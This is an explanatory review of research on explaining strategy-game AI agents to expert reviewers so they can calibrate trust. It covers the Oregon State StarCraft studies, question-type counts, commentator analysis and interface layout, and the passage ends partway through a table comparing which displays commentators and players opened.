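# Explaining game-playing AI agents to domain experts so they can decide how far to trust them

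## Strategy-game agents, expert reviewers and calibrated trust

Explainable AI research tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who depend on them. In one part of the field, an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, plays a strategy game. A person who knows the game well but has no training in AI reviews its play and decides how far to trust it. Between 2017 and 2022, a group at Oregon State University published a series of such studies with StarCraft players and commentators. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) looked back over several of them in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* and gave the reviewer one question to answer: in what circumstances would you let this agent play for you?

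An agent's win rate is not enough for an expert to decide how far to trust it. Suppose an agent wins 90 games in 100, and all ten losses came against opponents who attacked early. A player who expects an early attack should keep control, while one who expects a slow game can hand it over with few worries, even though the win rate is the same for both. In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) gave the example of an imagined test pilot who has to decide when a human should override an AI-powered aeroplane. Overall correctness statistics are little help to the pilot, who is accountable for the decision in this particular case.

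A win rate also depends on the opponents. Strategy games contain loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so an agent can score well against one field of players and badly against another. DeepMind's AlphaStar earned its high StarCraft II rating in anonymous online games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) noted in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that such games do not directly measure how much people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly.

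KataGo, a Go program published in 2019, plays far above human level, and many enthusiasts and professionals use it as a playing partner and analysis tool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported programs that beat it by exploiting its blind spots, without playing strong Go themselves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that one of these programs won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. They then tried three defences, but newly trained attackers got past all of them. Human amateurs easily learn to avoid the main weakness. An agent can therefore play superbly on average and still play terribly in the worst case. Strong players had used KataGo for three years, apparently without finding the problem, which weakens the case for relying on expert reviewers.

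Experts' judgments of agents can also conflict with win rates. *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which experienced StarCraft players played against bots and then ranked them differently from the bots' competition results. The difference alone does not show which ranking was right. The players may have noticed weaknesses that no rival bot exploited, or they may have overrated a style they liked. An explanation interface, the screens and controls through which a person inspects an agent's play and reasoning, should help a reviewer tell which of these happened.

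### The game

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, players fight for control of territory. Each StarCraft II player starts with some workers, who gather resources. Players spend these resources on buildings, which produce more workers, soldiers and better technology. To increase their income, players expand by building another base near fresh resources, but they must then defend that base too. Resources spent on the economy can't be spent on the army, so a player who invests heavily in the economy is vulnerable for a while. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro".

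Under a rule called the fog of war, players see only the ground near their own units and buildings, so they must send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. A reviewer watching a recording can usually see the whole map, so it is easy to blame an agent for ignoring an army it could not see.

StarCraft II is played in real time. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its program, reports that professionals take hundreds of actions per minute and that roughly 10^26 legal actions are available at an average moment. A game can last up to an hour, and the benefit of an early choice may appear only much later.

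Chess and Go are easier to review than StarCraft because both players see the whole board and they take turns, so every move is a natural decision point where a reviewer can stop and examine a choice. In StarCraft, somebody has to decide where one decision ends and the next begins. The Oregon State group avoided this problem in several studies by building a smaller game, Tug-of-War, with a StarCraft II editor. Two AI players make purchases at the end of each 30-second wave, for at most 40 rounds. The buildings they buy produce troops, which march down one of two lanes and fight without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings and banelings beat marines. Players can also buy pylons, which raise their income. A player wins by destroying one of the enemy's bases; if every base survives to the end, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

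### How a learned agent picks an action

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through experience: the program plays, collects rewards (for winning, say) and adjusts itself to collect more. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in the present situation:

π(a | s) = P[a | s]

Here s is the state, or what the agent has observed of it, and a is an action. Many agents also learn a value estimate, V(s), which predicts how much reward will follow from state s. If the only reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, V(s) is the estimated chance of winning. Neither the policy's probabilities nor V(s) come with reasons. If a policy gives "buy marines" a probability of 0.8, a reviewer who wants to know why can only look at the neural network's calculations.

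A model-free agent goes from situation to action without an explicit model of how the game will unfold. A model-based agent has learned such a model as well, and uses it to look ahead. Dodge and colleagues built one for Tug-of-War out of three learned parts, which work together at each decision point:

1. An action ranker scores the possible purchases, so that the agent can drop unpromising ones.
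2. A learned model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, given what both players do. The agent can apply it again to the predicted state, and so build up a tree of possible futures.
3. A value function scores the states at the ends of the branches, and the agent uses those scores to choose its purchase.

If buying banelings leads to futures worth 0.62 and buying a pylon leads to futures worth 0.55, the agent buys banelings. Dodge and colleagues regard the full tree as a sound and complete explanation of the choice, since the agent bases its choice on nothing else. The tree does explain the choice, but a neural network produces each prediction in it, so the reviewer can see that the agent expected marines and may not know why. A model-free agent has no predicted futures to inspect.

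### The reviewer's side: mental models, trust and reliance

A domain expert in these studies is someone with real experience of the game, though not always much, and no training in AI. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) recruited 20 undergraduates who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours, and excluded computer science students. One had played for 1,000 hours and two for exactly ten. The most expert participants are shoutcasters, who commentate on professional matches live, and what holds for them may not hold for a student with ten hours of play. Even so, these studies are unusual in using people who knew the task at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, and 20 of them used novices.

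Every reviewer forms a mental model, a personal picture of how the agent works, and uses it to predict what the agent will do. This is easy to confuse with the agent's own model of the game. The agent uses its own model to forecast that the enemy will field marines, while a reviewer's belief that the agent "always answers marines with banelings" is part of the reviewer's mental model and may be wrong. Penney and colleagues (2021) see the goal of explanations as improving mental models enough for tasks such as judging whether an agent is good enough. But mental models can be hard to change. Penney and colleagues cite a six-week study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted when managers could tolerate an interruption. Its users dropped some early misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models hardly changed.

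The standard distinction between trust and reliance goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act or following its advice. A questionnaire about trust can therefore mispredict reliance. A player may think highly of the agent's fighting but not use it because the battle has started and there is no time to switch it on. Another may doubt the agent but let it defend a base because nobody can defend two places at once.

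Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the agent plays well and low where it plays badly. If an agent handles ground attacks well but collapses against air attacks, a reviewer who trusts it completely is well calibrated for ground attacks and badly calibrated for air attacks. Lee and See added two finer concepts. Resolution is how far a person's trust changes when the agent's ability changes, and specificity is how closely the person ties trust to a particular function or moment. A reviewer who gives the agent six out of ten for everything may be right on average but not know when to take over. Knowing in what circumstances to trust the agent requires resolution and specificity, which an average score does not provide.

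Over-reliance is relying on the agent where it plays badly, and under-reliance is refusing to rely on it where it plays well. Both happen outside games, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

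Raees and Papangelis later reported evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Counting how often people follow the AI does not show this either, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will do well without ever telling good suggestions from bad ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that explanations calibrate trust among the field's false assumptions. It cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and over-relied on the AI. The experiment did not involve strategy games, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the result is still reason enough not to accept a reviewer's rising confidence as proof that an explanation worked.

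### Failures and faults

A reviewer who wants to know where the agent plays badly has two things to look for, failures and faults. A failure is a decision the user can see and finds inadequate, and a fault is the flawed reasoning behind it. Khanna and colleagues, who borrowed these terms from software engineering, compare a failure to a symptom and a fault to the disease.

One participant in an earlier Tug-of-War study complained, "Only two immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." The first sentence describes a failure, because the agent bought fewer immortals than the participant wanted. The second describes a fault, an error in the agent's prediction.

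An agent can also play well despite faulty reasoning. For example, it might buy immortals that defeat the arriving banelings, even though it had forecast no enemy troops. Anyone watching the replay would approve of the purchase, but it was a lucky guess, and the same forecasting error may lose the next game. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and excuse a bad decision because the agent won. Under Khanna and colleagues' definition, that decision is still a failure even if later decisions make up for it.

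Under this definition, whether a decision counts as a failure depends on the user's own standards, so two competent reviewers can watch the same purchase and disagree about whether it was a failure. Khanna and colleagues accept this, reasoning that several courses of action may turn out well and that there is often no objective right answer to check against.

### Questions, and the cost of answering them

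Reviewers look for failures and faults by asking questions. Lim and Dey studied what people want to know about AI systems in everyday applications and sorted their questions into types. The StarCraft researchers used five of these types and added a sixth, Judgment, because people also wanted to know whether a move was good. The examples here come from players in the 2017 study, who believed they were watching an AI but were actually watching a recording of two human professionals.

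| Question type | What the person wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | What a player did, or anything else about the state of the game | "So he just killed a scout right?" |
| What Could Happen | What may happen next, or could have happened | "What's he gonna do in response?" |
| Why Did | The reason for an action | "What was the point of that?" |
| Why Didn't | The reason an action did not occur | "Why aren't they attacking the base?" |
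| How To | Rules, tips and general strategy | "You have to build a cybernetics core, right?" |
| Judgment | How good or bad an action was | "is it worth it to waste four units the second time?" |

Lim and Dey used the What type for questions about what the system was doing. Penney and colleagues (2021) broadened it to include any question about the state of the game, which may partly explain why What questions outnumber Why questions in the StarCraft results. Later studies by the same group also used Lim and Dey's types for questions about a system's inputs, internal model and outputs.

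A person with a question has to find the answer somewhere on a crowded screen. Information foraging theory describes this search by analogy with an animal hunting for food. A patch is a place that holds information, such as the small overview map or the tab that lists what each player is building. A cue is a visible sign that points to a patch. For example, two armies drawing close on the map suggest that the list of units will soon be worth checking. Cost is the time and effort of reaching a patch. The person compares what the current patch still offers with what another might offer, given the time and effort of getting there, and moves when the other seems better.

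These are estimates based on cues and past experience, and they are often wrong. In a real-time game, play also continues across the rest of the map while the reviewer reads a tab. The theory had already helped researchers study how people browse the web and debug software. It appealed to researchers partly because its terms are not specific to StarCraft, and they hoped to draw conclusions about other interfaces.

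### Why researchers chose games, and who paid

Planning in RTS games is hard because players face an opponent, have incomplete information and must act under time pressure. StarCraft also had mature tools for replaying and inspecting matches, many experienced players, and professional commentators who already explained play. Few serious domains could match these advantages.

Much of the money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, whose explainable AI programme ran for four years from May 2017. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe 11 teams building explainable systems and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation. The two test areas were data analytics, where an analyst has to decide which of a system's findings to believe, and autonomy, where an operator has to decide which future tasks to delegate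 to an autonomous system. The operator's decision is a military version of the game reviewer's. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), had already listed questions a user would want to ask, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

Oregon State worked on autonomy, with a custom RTS game and an interface based on information foraging. Two other teams, led by the University of California, Berkeley, and Charles River Analytics, also chose StarCraft II as a test problem. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's retrospective on the programme, called many seemingly high-performing agents "extremely brittle".

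Researchers still use RTS games for this kind of work. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explained a model-free agent through causal graphs and asked experts for their views in an exploratory study. They used MicroRTS, a simplified RTS game on a 16-by-16 grid in which both sides see everything, so reviewers did not have to deal with hidden information.

The papers discuss transfer to other fields only briefly. Penney and colleagues (2017) wrote that the constraints of RTS games carry over to the real world, and that improved agents could be useful in, for example, planning missions for fleets of unmanned aircraft. Khanna and colleagues mention the games as a proxy for dangerous situations such as military operations. These are reasons for choosing the games. The participants in the Oregon State studies reviewed StarCraft and smaller games like it, and nobody tested the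 same methods on a drone mission.

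## What expert users ask and what explanations tell them

Designers of an explanation interface must decide which questions it will answer, so they should find out what reviewers ask before they build it, because intuition is a poor guide. When the Oregon State group began its StarCraft studies, other researchers had already worked on Why and Why Not explanations for robots, email filters and database queries, because earlier studies had found those questions in high demand. The StarCraft players mostly asked what was happening on the screen, which surprised the group.

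### Two ways of collecting questions

One way to learn what expert users ask is to listen to them. Penney and colleagues recorded pairs of players thinking aloud as they watched a replay. They chose pairs because people who work together normally keep talking. The drawback is that participants direct their questions to their partners, who know no more than they do about the reasons of the player in the replay.

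The other method is to study people who explain the game for a living. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) analysed live commentary on professional matches. Commentators can't hear their audience, so they have to guess what viewers are wondering and answer it. The data is easy to collect because the recordings already exist. But nobody asks questions in a commentary, and researchers have to infer which question each remark would answer.

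Both methods depend on people sorting remarks into types, a process researchers call coding. To check that the types are clear enough, two researchers code the same sample separately and compare their labels. The Oregon State group measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of labels that the two researchers applied. If one labels a remark both What and What Could Happen and the other labels it only What, they share one label out of two, and J is 0.5. The researchers reached 80% agreement on about a third of the commentary and then divided the rest. They later coded the players' questions, relying on that earlier agreement.

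### What the players asked

The 20 students in the demand study had played StarCraft casually for 93 hours on average and competitively for another 47. All ten pairs watched the same 16-minute tournament game between two professionals. The screen labelled the players "Human" and "CPU1". To get the pairs to look for weaknesses, the researchers told them CPU1 was an unfinished AI with some flaws. The pairs could pause, rewind, change the speed and open tabs with more detail. They had to write down each event they thought critical to the outcome and when it happened. Some finished in 20 minutes, and one pair took just over an hour.

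Between them they asked 202 questions aloud. What accounted for 148, or 73%. Why Did and Why Didn't together came to 21, about 10%.

Because the What label is so broad, Penney and colleagues broke it down further in their 2021 article:

| Kind of What question | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object or action | "Is that an Overseer there?" | 59 (43%) |
| Quantity | "Wait, second Gateway or first Gateway?" | 25 (18%) |
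| The past | "When did he get zerglings?" | 24 (17%) |
| Clearing up confusion | "What's going on over here?" | 19 (14%) |
| Location | "Where did that probe go?" | 7 (5%) |
| What a player can see | "Aren't they seeing each other?" | 4 (3%) |

The rows add up to 138, ten short of the 148 What questions, and the percentages are shares of the 138. The article's text gives 15 questions about the past, as does the 2017 paper, but the table lists 24. The better figure is 24, because it comes from a later classification with its own agreement check (83%). Part of that number is due to the set-up, since some pairs asked about past events to fill in the times on their forms.

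Participants most often asked basic questions about what they were looking at, even though they averaged well over a hundred hours of play. An interface could answer many of these questions with a label or a count. Finding the answers by hand was slow. One pair, for example, opened seven places on the screen to learn whether a player was building anything new.

The share of What questions is still 73% without the two pairs who asked the most questions. Pair 10 asked 89 questions and Pair 3 asked 51, together 140 of the 202. Of the 62 questions from the other eight pairs, 45 were What questions. What questions also made up at least half of every pair's questions, although two pairs asked only one question each.

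The Why questions do not pass the same check, so their share of about 10% is much less reliable than the 73% figure. Pair 10 asked 13 of the 21, and five pairs asked none. Why questions made up 15% of Pair 10's questions, against 7% for everyone else. Pair 10 also took the longest over the replay and rewound it extensively. With only one such pair, it is impossible to tell whether taking more time led to more Why questions or whether these two people were simply more curious.

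The questions people ask aloud don't show everything they are curious about. Pair 4 asked only one question during its 32 minutes on the task, although it paused many times to explain the state of the game and wrote down 45 critical events.

### What the commentators explained

For the supply study, Dodge and colleagues randomly picked one game from each of ten matches played at top-level tournaments in 2016 and 2017. Sixteen commentators covered these games, always two at a time. Commentators fill quiet moments with jokes, so the researchers first removed everything that did not help explain the game, which left 1,024 explanations.

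Of the 1,024 remarks, 595 answered a What question, 376 What Could Happen, 233 How To and 112 Judgment. Only 27 answered Why Did and six Why Didn't. The counts exceed the total because one remark can answer several questions. All ten pairs of commentators used the types in similar proportions, so the pattern probably reflects a habit of the profession rather than the style of one or two people.

A Why answer is harder to produce than a What answer because it has to connect two moments in the game. In one of the few examples, the commentators explained that a player had seen the enemy's first flying units and would therefore invest in air defences. They had to remember what the player had scouted and use it to predict what the player would build, all while following the game. Commentators often interrupted themselves and each other because something new had happened.

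The commentators also had quicker ways to convey reasons. One described marines moving in to kill a player's workers and added that the player needed some units there, which combines What with What Could Happen. The commentator didn't state a cause, but a knowledgeable listener would understand that the units were needed to protect the workers. Another commentator gave the rule that when the enemy has four units on the other side of the map, you need more fighters and so can build fewer workers. Dodge and colleagues would classify this as How To, but it also explains why the player had stopped making workers. They call these combinations a "satisficing" approximation of Why, one that is good enough given the time available.

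Designers can also learn from the level of detail commentators chose. Commentators usually gave exact numbers for workers (46 mentions, against 12 with a vague quantity such as "some"), but for cheap soldiers they often said only "a lot" or "not enough". Penney and colleagues suggest that counting a large army is tedious and that one more weak unit hardly matters, whereas workers are important and the screen already shows how many there are. Commentators also used distance and speed as shorthand for strategy. A "really quick third" base, for example, means that the player is putting money into the economy and not the army. For someone judging a decision, hearing that there are too many marines to handle may be more useful than an exact count of 43.

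Commentators don't have to answer questions, so their habits don't show how experts respond to them. An earlier study, *Explaining how to play real-time strategy games* (Metoyer, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), paired five experienced players of Wargus, a counterpart of the commercial game Warcraft II, with five novices. Each expert played two games while explaining them, and the novice asked about anything unclear. Novices asked questions especially often after the expert gave an instruction, such as to build a farm. Experts followed a question with a fact about the game 45% of the time, a constraint (such as archers requiring wood) 13% of the time, and a statement of their goal only 2% of the time.

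Unlike a commentator who watches someone else play, these experts knew their own reasons, and they could summarise their strategies succinctly in a questionnaire afterwards. During the game, they mostly talked about particular objects, places and amounts. Some of these details may have answered Why questions, since "building archers requires wood" can be a good reason for cutting down trees, but Metoyer and colleagues did not sort the novices' questions by type. These results suggest that a useful answer is often a fact the listener was missing, and that people who want an overall account of the strategy should ask for it after the game.

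### Supply beside demand

| Question type | Players' questions | Commentators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| What | 148 (73%) | 595 (44%) |
| What Could Happen | 16 (8%) | 376 (28%) |
| Why Did | 14 (7%) | 27 (2%) |
| How To | 9 (4%) | 233 (17%) |
| Judgment | 8 (4%) | 112 (8%) |
| Why Didn't | 7 (3%) | 6 (under 1%) |
| Total | 202 | 1,349 |

What players ask and what commentators explain match most closely on the most common questions. Identifying things made up 43% of the players' What questions and 56% of the commentators' What answers. Quantities made up 18% of those questions and 28% of those answers.

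Players asked about past events in 17% of their What questions, but commentators covered them in only 3% of their What answers. (The 2017 paper, based on two games, reported about 10% for commentators.) Live commentators can't rewind to check when a building went up, but designers have no reason to copy this limit in an interface that keeps a record of the game.

Predictions (What Could Happen) and advice (How To) together account for 45% of the commentators' answers but only 12% of the players' questions. Penney and colleagues think this is where professionals add something that audiences value and cannot easily get elsewhere. The players may also have asked their partners for few predictions because the partners were no better at making them. Someone reviewing an agent to decide when to let it play has to anticipate what it will do, and an interface that shows the agent's predictions lets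 the reviewer check them against the game. Advice on how to play StarCraft well is less obviously useful for that decision.

The figures for Why are low on both sides, but players asked for reasons about four times as often, proportionally, as commentators gave them. Describing the result as a general match between supply and demand makes this difference easy to miss. *What Should Be in an XAI Explanation?* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2018) uses that match to propose commentators as a "gold standard" for the content, timing and construction of explanations. The proposal is reasonable for naming and counting things, but a system that copied commentators faithfully would also say little about the past or about reasons.

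Neither the commentators nor the players could see the reasoning of the player they were watching, so both may have talked about the state of the game because that was all they could find out. This is a further problem with treating their agreement as confirmation. The 2017 demand paper took it as a sign that the players' questions were typical, and the 2018 paper took it as a reason to imitate the commentators.

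### The case for Why

Lim and Dey, however, found in 2009 that Why was the explanation people demanded most from everyday applications that act on what they detect about a user's situation. Dodge and colleagues report that about 48 of the 250 participants, or 19%, demanded it, and contrast this with the 3% of commentators' remarks that answered Why. Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, summarizing the same research in *Wait, But Why?* (2021), report that people who received Why explanations were better at predicting a system's output than people who received other kinds or none.

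The contrast between 19% and 3% is smaller than it looks, because Lim and Dey's 19% is a share of people and the StarCraft study's 3% is a share of remarks. In the StarCraft study, five of the ten pairs asked for a reason at least once. This is still not the same measure as Lim and Dey's, but it doesn't suggest that players are indifferent to reasons.

The replay probably kept the number of Why questions down, because the supposed AI was a tournament professional who played much as experienced players expect. Lim and Dey had found that people ask Why more when a system does something unexpected, and about half the Why questions in the StarCraft study came from surprises. One participant, for example, saw a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent them to fight. Pairs 4 and 5 asked no Why questions and made remarks such as "This is a standard build." A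 learned agent with strange habits would give reviewers far more to ask about. When a commentator later reviewed AlphaStar's games with time to pause, one of his questions was why its unusually large number of workers was good or bad.

Working with a partner may also have affected which questions people asked. People seldom ask a question that they know the other person cannot answer. A fellow student can say whether a unit on the screen is an Overseer, but not why CPU1 left its army in a corner. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged questions. It would have discouraged Why questions much more than What questions, which makes it the most serious objection to the 73% figure.

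Players also asked some Why questions indirectly. One remarked that it was interesting that the AI still hadn't taken the gas at some of its bases, which plainly raises the question of why not. Penney and colleagues classed a similar remark from the same pair, "interesting that it's not even using those", as a What question, along with "What the hell was that?" They counted nine What questions that expressed surprise in this way. They also warn that dividing speech into separate remarks may have split some Why questions in half.

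Counting all nine What questions that expressed surprise as Why questions would raise Why from 21 to 30, or 15% of the total, and lower What to 139, or 69%. The two groups would then be equal only if the pairs had thought of more than a hundred other Why questions without asking them. That is conceivable, given who was there to answer, but there is no evidence for it.

Some evidence supports explanations that answer What questions. Time pressure cannot fully explain why the players asked for so few reasons, since they could pause. Penney and colleagues also cite a study of smart homes in which users were strongly interested in What and had little interest in most other types of question, and a study of simulated air combat in which the distribution of question types was similar to StarCraft's. Giving reasons can also make a system seem better than it is. Penney and colleagues describe research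 on Facebook's news feed in which telling people why the algorithm works as it does made them more confident in it without improving the kind of trust that weighs costs and benefits.

Much of the dispute comes from assuming that the questions users ask most often are the most important. A reviewer may need to identify fifty units in a game, and each answer takes a second. The same reviewer may ask only once why the agent left its base undefended, then decide based on the answer never to use it against early attacks. "What" questions help a reviewer notice a failure, but finding the fault behind it requires a "Why" question. An interface that answered only the most common questions would leave users unable to tell a sound decision from a lucky one. The counts are a good guide to what should always be visible, but they don't justify leaving out explanations of why the agent acted.

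### A test in Dota 2

Dodge and colleagues had left open why commentators give so few reasons. A well-informed audience may not need them, the audience may want them but have no time to take them in, or commentators may be unable to produce them fast enough. Robertson and colleagues tried to settle this with an experiment on Dota 2, a strategy game in which two teams of five players fight over a fixed map.

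The researchers recruited 131 people who had played the game recently and kept the results of 111. Everyone watched the first ten minutes of a professional match with its commentary and could not pause it. One group had only the broadcast. The other two also had a map beside the video, where a marker appeared for each of 12 events. Clicking a marker opened a short text with a title and picture. One of these groups read What texts, which summarised each event in about 22 words. The other read Why texts of about 75 words, each written by one of three highly ranked players whom the researchers had asked to link causes and effects.

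Afterwards the participants rated their mental effort from one to nine and took a seven-question quiz. Each question asked which of the ten players was at the centre of an event.

| Group | Average quiz score (out of 7) | Average mental effort (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Map with What texts | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Map with Why texts | 4.64 | 6.20 |

If the groups did not differ, gaps this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, for both the quiz and the effort ratings. Robertson and colleagues found only two statistically significant differences between pairs of groups. The What group scored higher on the quiz than the broadcast-only group, and the Why group reported more effort than the broadcast-only group. They conclude that informed viewers benefit from explanations but find Why answers too demanding to process in real time.

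The first half of that conclusion is fairly well supported. The What group happened to have weaker players on average than the other groups, which should have lowered its score. But the broadcast-only group had no map, so the benefit may have come from the markers, titles and pictures that showed people where to look. The researchers also excluded anyone in the map groups who had clicked on fewer than half the markers. They couldn't apply this test to the broadcast-only group, so the map groups may have ended up with more attentive people.

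The experiment does not show that Why texts are worse than What texts, because the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The Why texts were also more than three times as long, and Robertson and colleagues accept that length probably added to the effort. The quiz asked only What questions, so someone who had learned why a player abandoned a lane would have got no credit for it. A fairer comparison would use texts of equal length and test both whether people remembered the names and whether they understood the causes.

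For game review, the experiment by Robertson and colleagues is most informative about watching live, where short What summaries are a safe choice. A reviewer with a recording can pause it to read an explanation, and Robertson and colleagues suggest saving detailed Why explanations for lulls in the action. They did not ask anyone to judge an agent, so their results don't show which kind of text would help a reviewer decide when to rely on one.

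### Eliciting questions for a new game

These counts will not transfer exactly to another game. In chess, nobody needs to ask where a piece is, so the share of What questions ought to be smaller. A designer is better off reusing the methods than the percentages. The steps below combine the methods with remedies for the weaknesses described above, but this combination is untested.

1. **Recruit the people who will do the reviewing.** They should know the game as well as the eventual users will and have no training in AI. Put them in pairs, and expect some pairs to talk far more than others. Ten pairs were enough to show that What dominated in StarCraft, but too few to give a reliable figure for Why.

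2. **Show them the real agent.** Include a game it lost and some play that experienced players find odd. If the agent doesn't exist yet, a recording of human players can stand in for it, but it will probably produce too few Why questions.

3. **Set the real task.** Ask each pair to decide in what circumstances they would let the agent play for them. Let software record the times of events, so that nobody has to ask about them merely to fill in a form.

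4. **Give them someone who can answer.** A developer with access to the agent's records could sit in and answer what the records allow, and admit it when they don't. People then have a reason to ask Why. The answers will influence later questions, so have each pair watch one game without the developer first.

5. **Vary the time pressure.** Play one game straight through and let the pair pause and rewind another. Questions that appear only in the second game belong in a review tool and can stay out of a live display.

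6. **Go back over the recording with the pair.** Stop wherever they paused, fell silent or sounded surprised, and ask what they wanted to know. Penney and colleagues asked "Did you find what you expected to find?" after players had looked something up. This is the best chance of catching questions that nobody spoke aloud.

7. **Sort the questions, and keep surprise separate.** Use the six types from the StarCraft studies and divide What into smaller kinds, since a question about a unit's name and one about an event five minutes ago need different answers. Mark expressions of surprise whatever their grammar, so that "interesting that it's not using those" doesn't vanish into the What total. Two people should code the same sample and compare their labels before dividing up the rest.

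8. **Count by pair as well as in total.** Remove the most talkative pairs and see whether the proportions hold. Also note which answers changed the pair's mind about when to use the agent. A question that came up once and changed a verdict deserves a place in the interface.

9. **Compare the result with expert commentary, if the game has any.** Commentary can supply vocabulary and a suitable level of detail. Where reviewers ask about something that commentators rarely mention, as with past events in StarCraft, the designer will have to find the answer in the game record or in the agent itself.

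## Laying out the interface so reviewers do not miss key events

Once designers know what reviewers ask, they have to decide where to put the answers on the screen. The StarCraft players in the 2017 study could already find most of the answers to their What questions and reach almost any point in the replay with a few clicks. They still missed events that they themselves seemed to consider important.

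### Why available information goes unseen

Penney and colleagues describe three costs of looking for information. The navigation cost is the clicking, scrolling and rewinding needed to reach a patch. The cognitive cost is the effort of choosing where to look and remembering what was happening elsewhere. The information cost is what the reviewer loses by not looking.

Lowering one of these costs usually raises another. A reviewer who checks every corner of the map has to click and remember a lot, while one who follows a single army misses everything else. Rewinding recovers lost information, but the reviewer has to find the right moment and then keep two points in the game in mind. Information costs also build up. Someone who overlooks a new base in minute five may be baffled in minute ten by the large army built with its income.

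Researchers had seen these difficulties before in studies of programmers looking for bugs. A programmer usually has only a few paths to follow, though each may be long, and can ignore the database code if the fault is in the display. In StarCraft, most paths are short, but many are open at once and any of them could matter. Every action in the game may open a new path or make something the reviewer already knows out of date, and the cues disappear quickly. Penney and colleagues call this the "many paths" problem.

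In interviews after the session, the researchers asked the pairs why they had looked where they did, and sorted the 141 reasons they gave. Sixty-five (46%) were general monitoring, such as seeing how a fight was going, and 29 (21%) were checks on something that might have changed since the last look. Only 36 (26%) were reactions to a new event. About two thirds of the reasons were therefore about keeping up with the game, and an interface could save players much of that work by keeping the information in view.

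### What the players missed

The ten pairs of students took 33 minutes and 42 seconds on average to review a 16-minute game, or about 2.1 times its length. At that rate, ten games would take more than five and a half hours. A commentator and a professional player who reviewed AlphaStar's games with full control of the replay were faster, taking about 1.25 times the length of the game.

The replay had eight expansions: three in the first two minutes, two more by 6:30, and the last three between 11:20 and 13:45. Eight of the ten pairs listed at least three expansions as critical to the outcome, but only Pair 3 listed all eight.

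| Pair | Time taken | Expansions noted (of 8) | Kept the production list on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:48 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 20:40 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 55:08 | 8 | No |
| 4 | 32:16 | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | 24:23 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 31:56 | 6 | No |
| 7 | 29:49 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | 21:27 | 0 | No |
| 9 | 39:17 | 7 | No |
| 10 | 61:14 | 6 | No |

(Pair 4 made an eighth note, but it was about preparing to expand.)

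Taking longer did not reliably help. Pairs 1 and 2 noted seven expansions in under 21 minutes, and Pair 10 noted six in an hour. Pair 3's perfect score may be partly due to filling in the form, since nine of its 12 rewinds were to look up times for it.

The eight pairs that noted any expansions left out 13 of a possible 64. Penney and colleagues found that something had distracted the players in nine of these cases: units that were fighting or looked as if they might in eight, and a scout in the other. Pair 7, for example, missed the last expansion while following some soldiers who turned out to be "still just chilling". Players missed that expansion most often, when the game contained hundreds of objects. But some also missed the one at 1:30, when there were only 13 objects and no fighting, so a crowded screen does not fully explain the omissions.

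A pair that wrote no note about an expansion may still have seen it. The form asked for critical events, and a pair might have watched a base go up and thought it unimportant. Pairs 5 and 8 may have thought this about all eight expansions. The researchers inferred that the other pairs had missed an expansion because those pairs had noted similar events before or afterwards. They could have settled the question by asking the pairs during the interview whether they had seen each base.

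Similarly, notes about scouting nearly stopped when fighting began, at about five minutes, although both sides kept scouting. Of the 228 notes on the whole game, 98 were about fighting and 23 were about scouting. The match's commentators made 18 remarks about scouting, most of them after 5:20. Around the twelfth minute, they pointed out that one player could see "nothing but darkness everywhere".

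The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because commentators can mention something without calling it critical. Some players also kept talking about what the supposed AI could see after they stopped writing it down. Still, a reviewer who loses track of scouting cannot tell whether an agent ignored an approaching army or never saw it, which are different faults.

### How commentators watch a game

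The commentators' routine dealt with some of these problems. Dodge and colleagues found that commentators almost always kept the production list on screen. It shows what each player is building, with a progress bar for every item. When two armies drew close, commentators often opened the list of current units to compare them. After the fight they sometimes checked the losses, then returned to the production list. To judge a player's scouting, they switched the map to show only what that player could see.

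The table shows how many times commentators and players opened each kind of display. It leaves out the small overview map, which both groups used too often to count.

| Display | Commentators (ten games) | Players (ten pairs, one game) |
|---|---|---|
| Current units | 51 (46%) | 13 (21%) |
| One player's own view | 36 (32%) | 15 (24%) |
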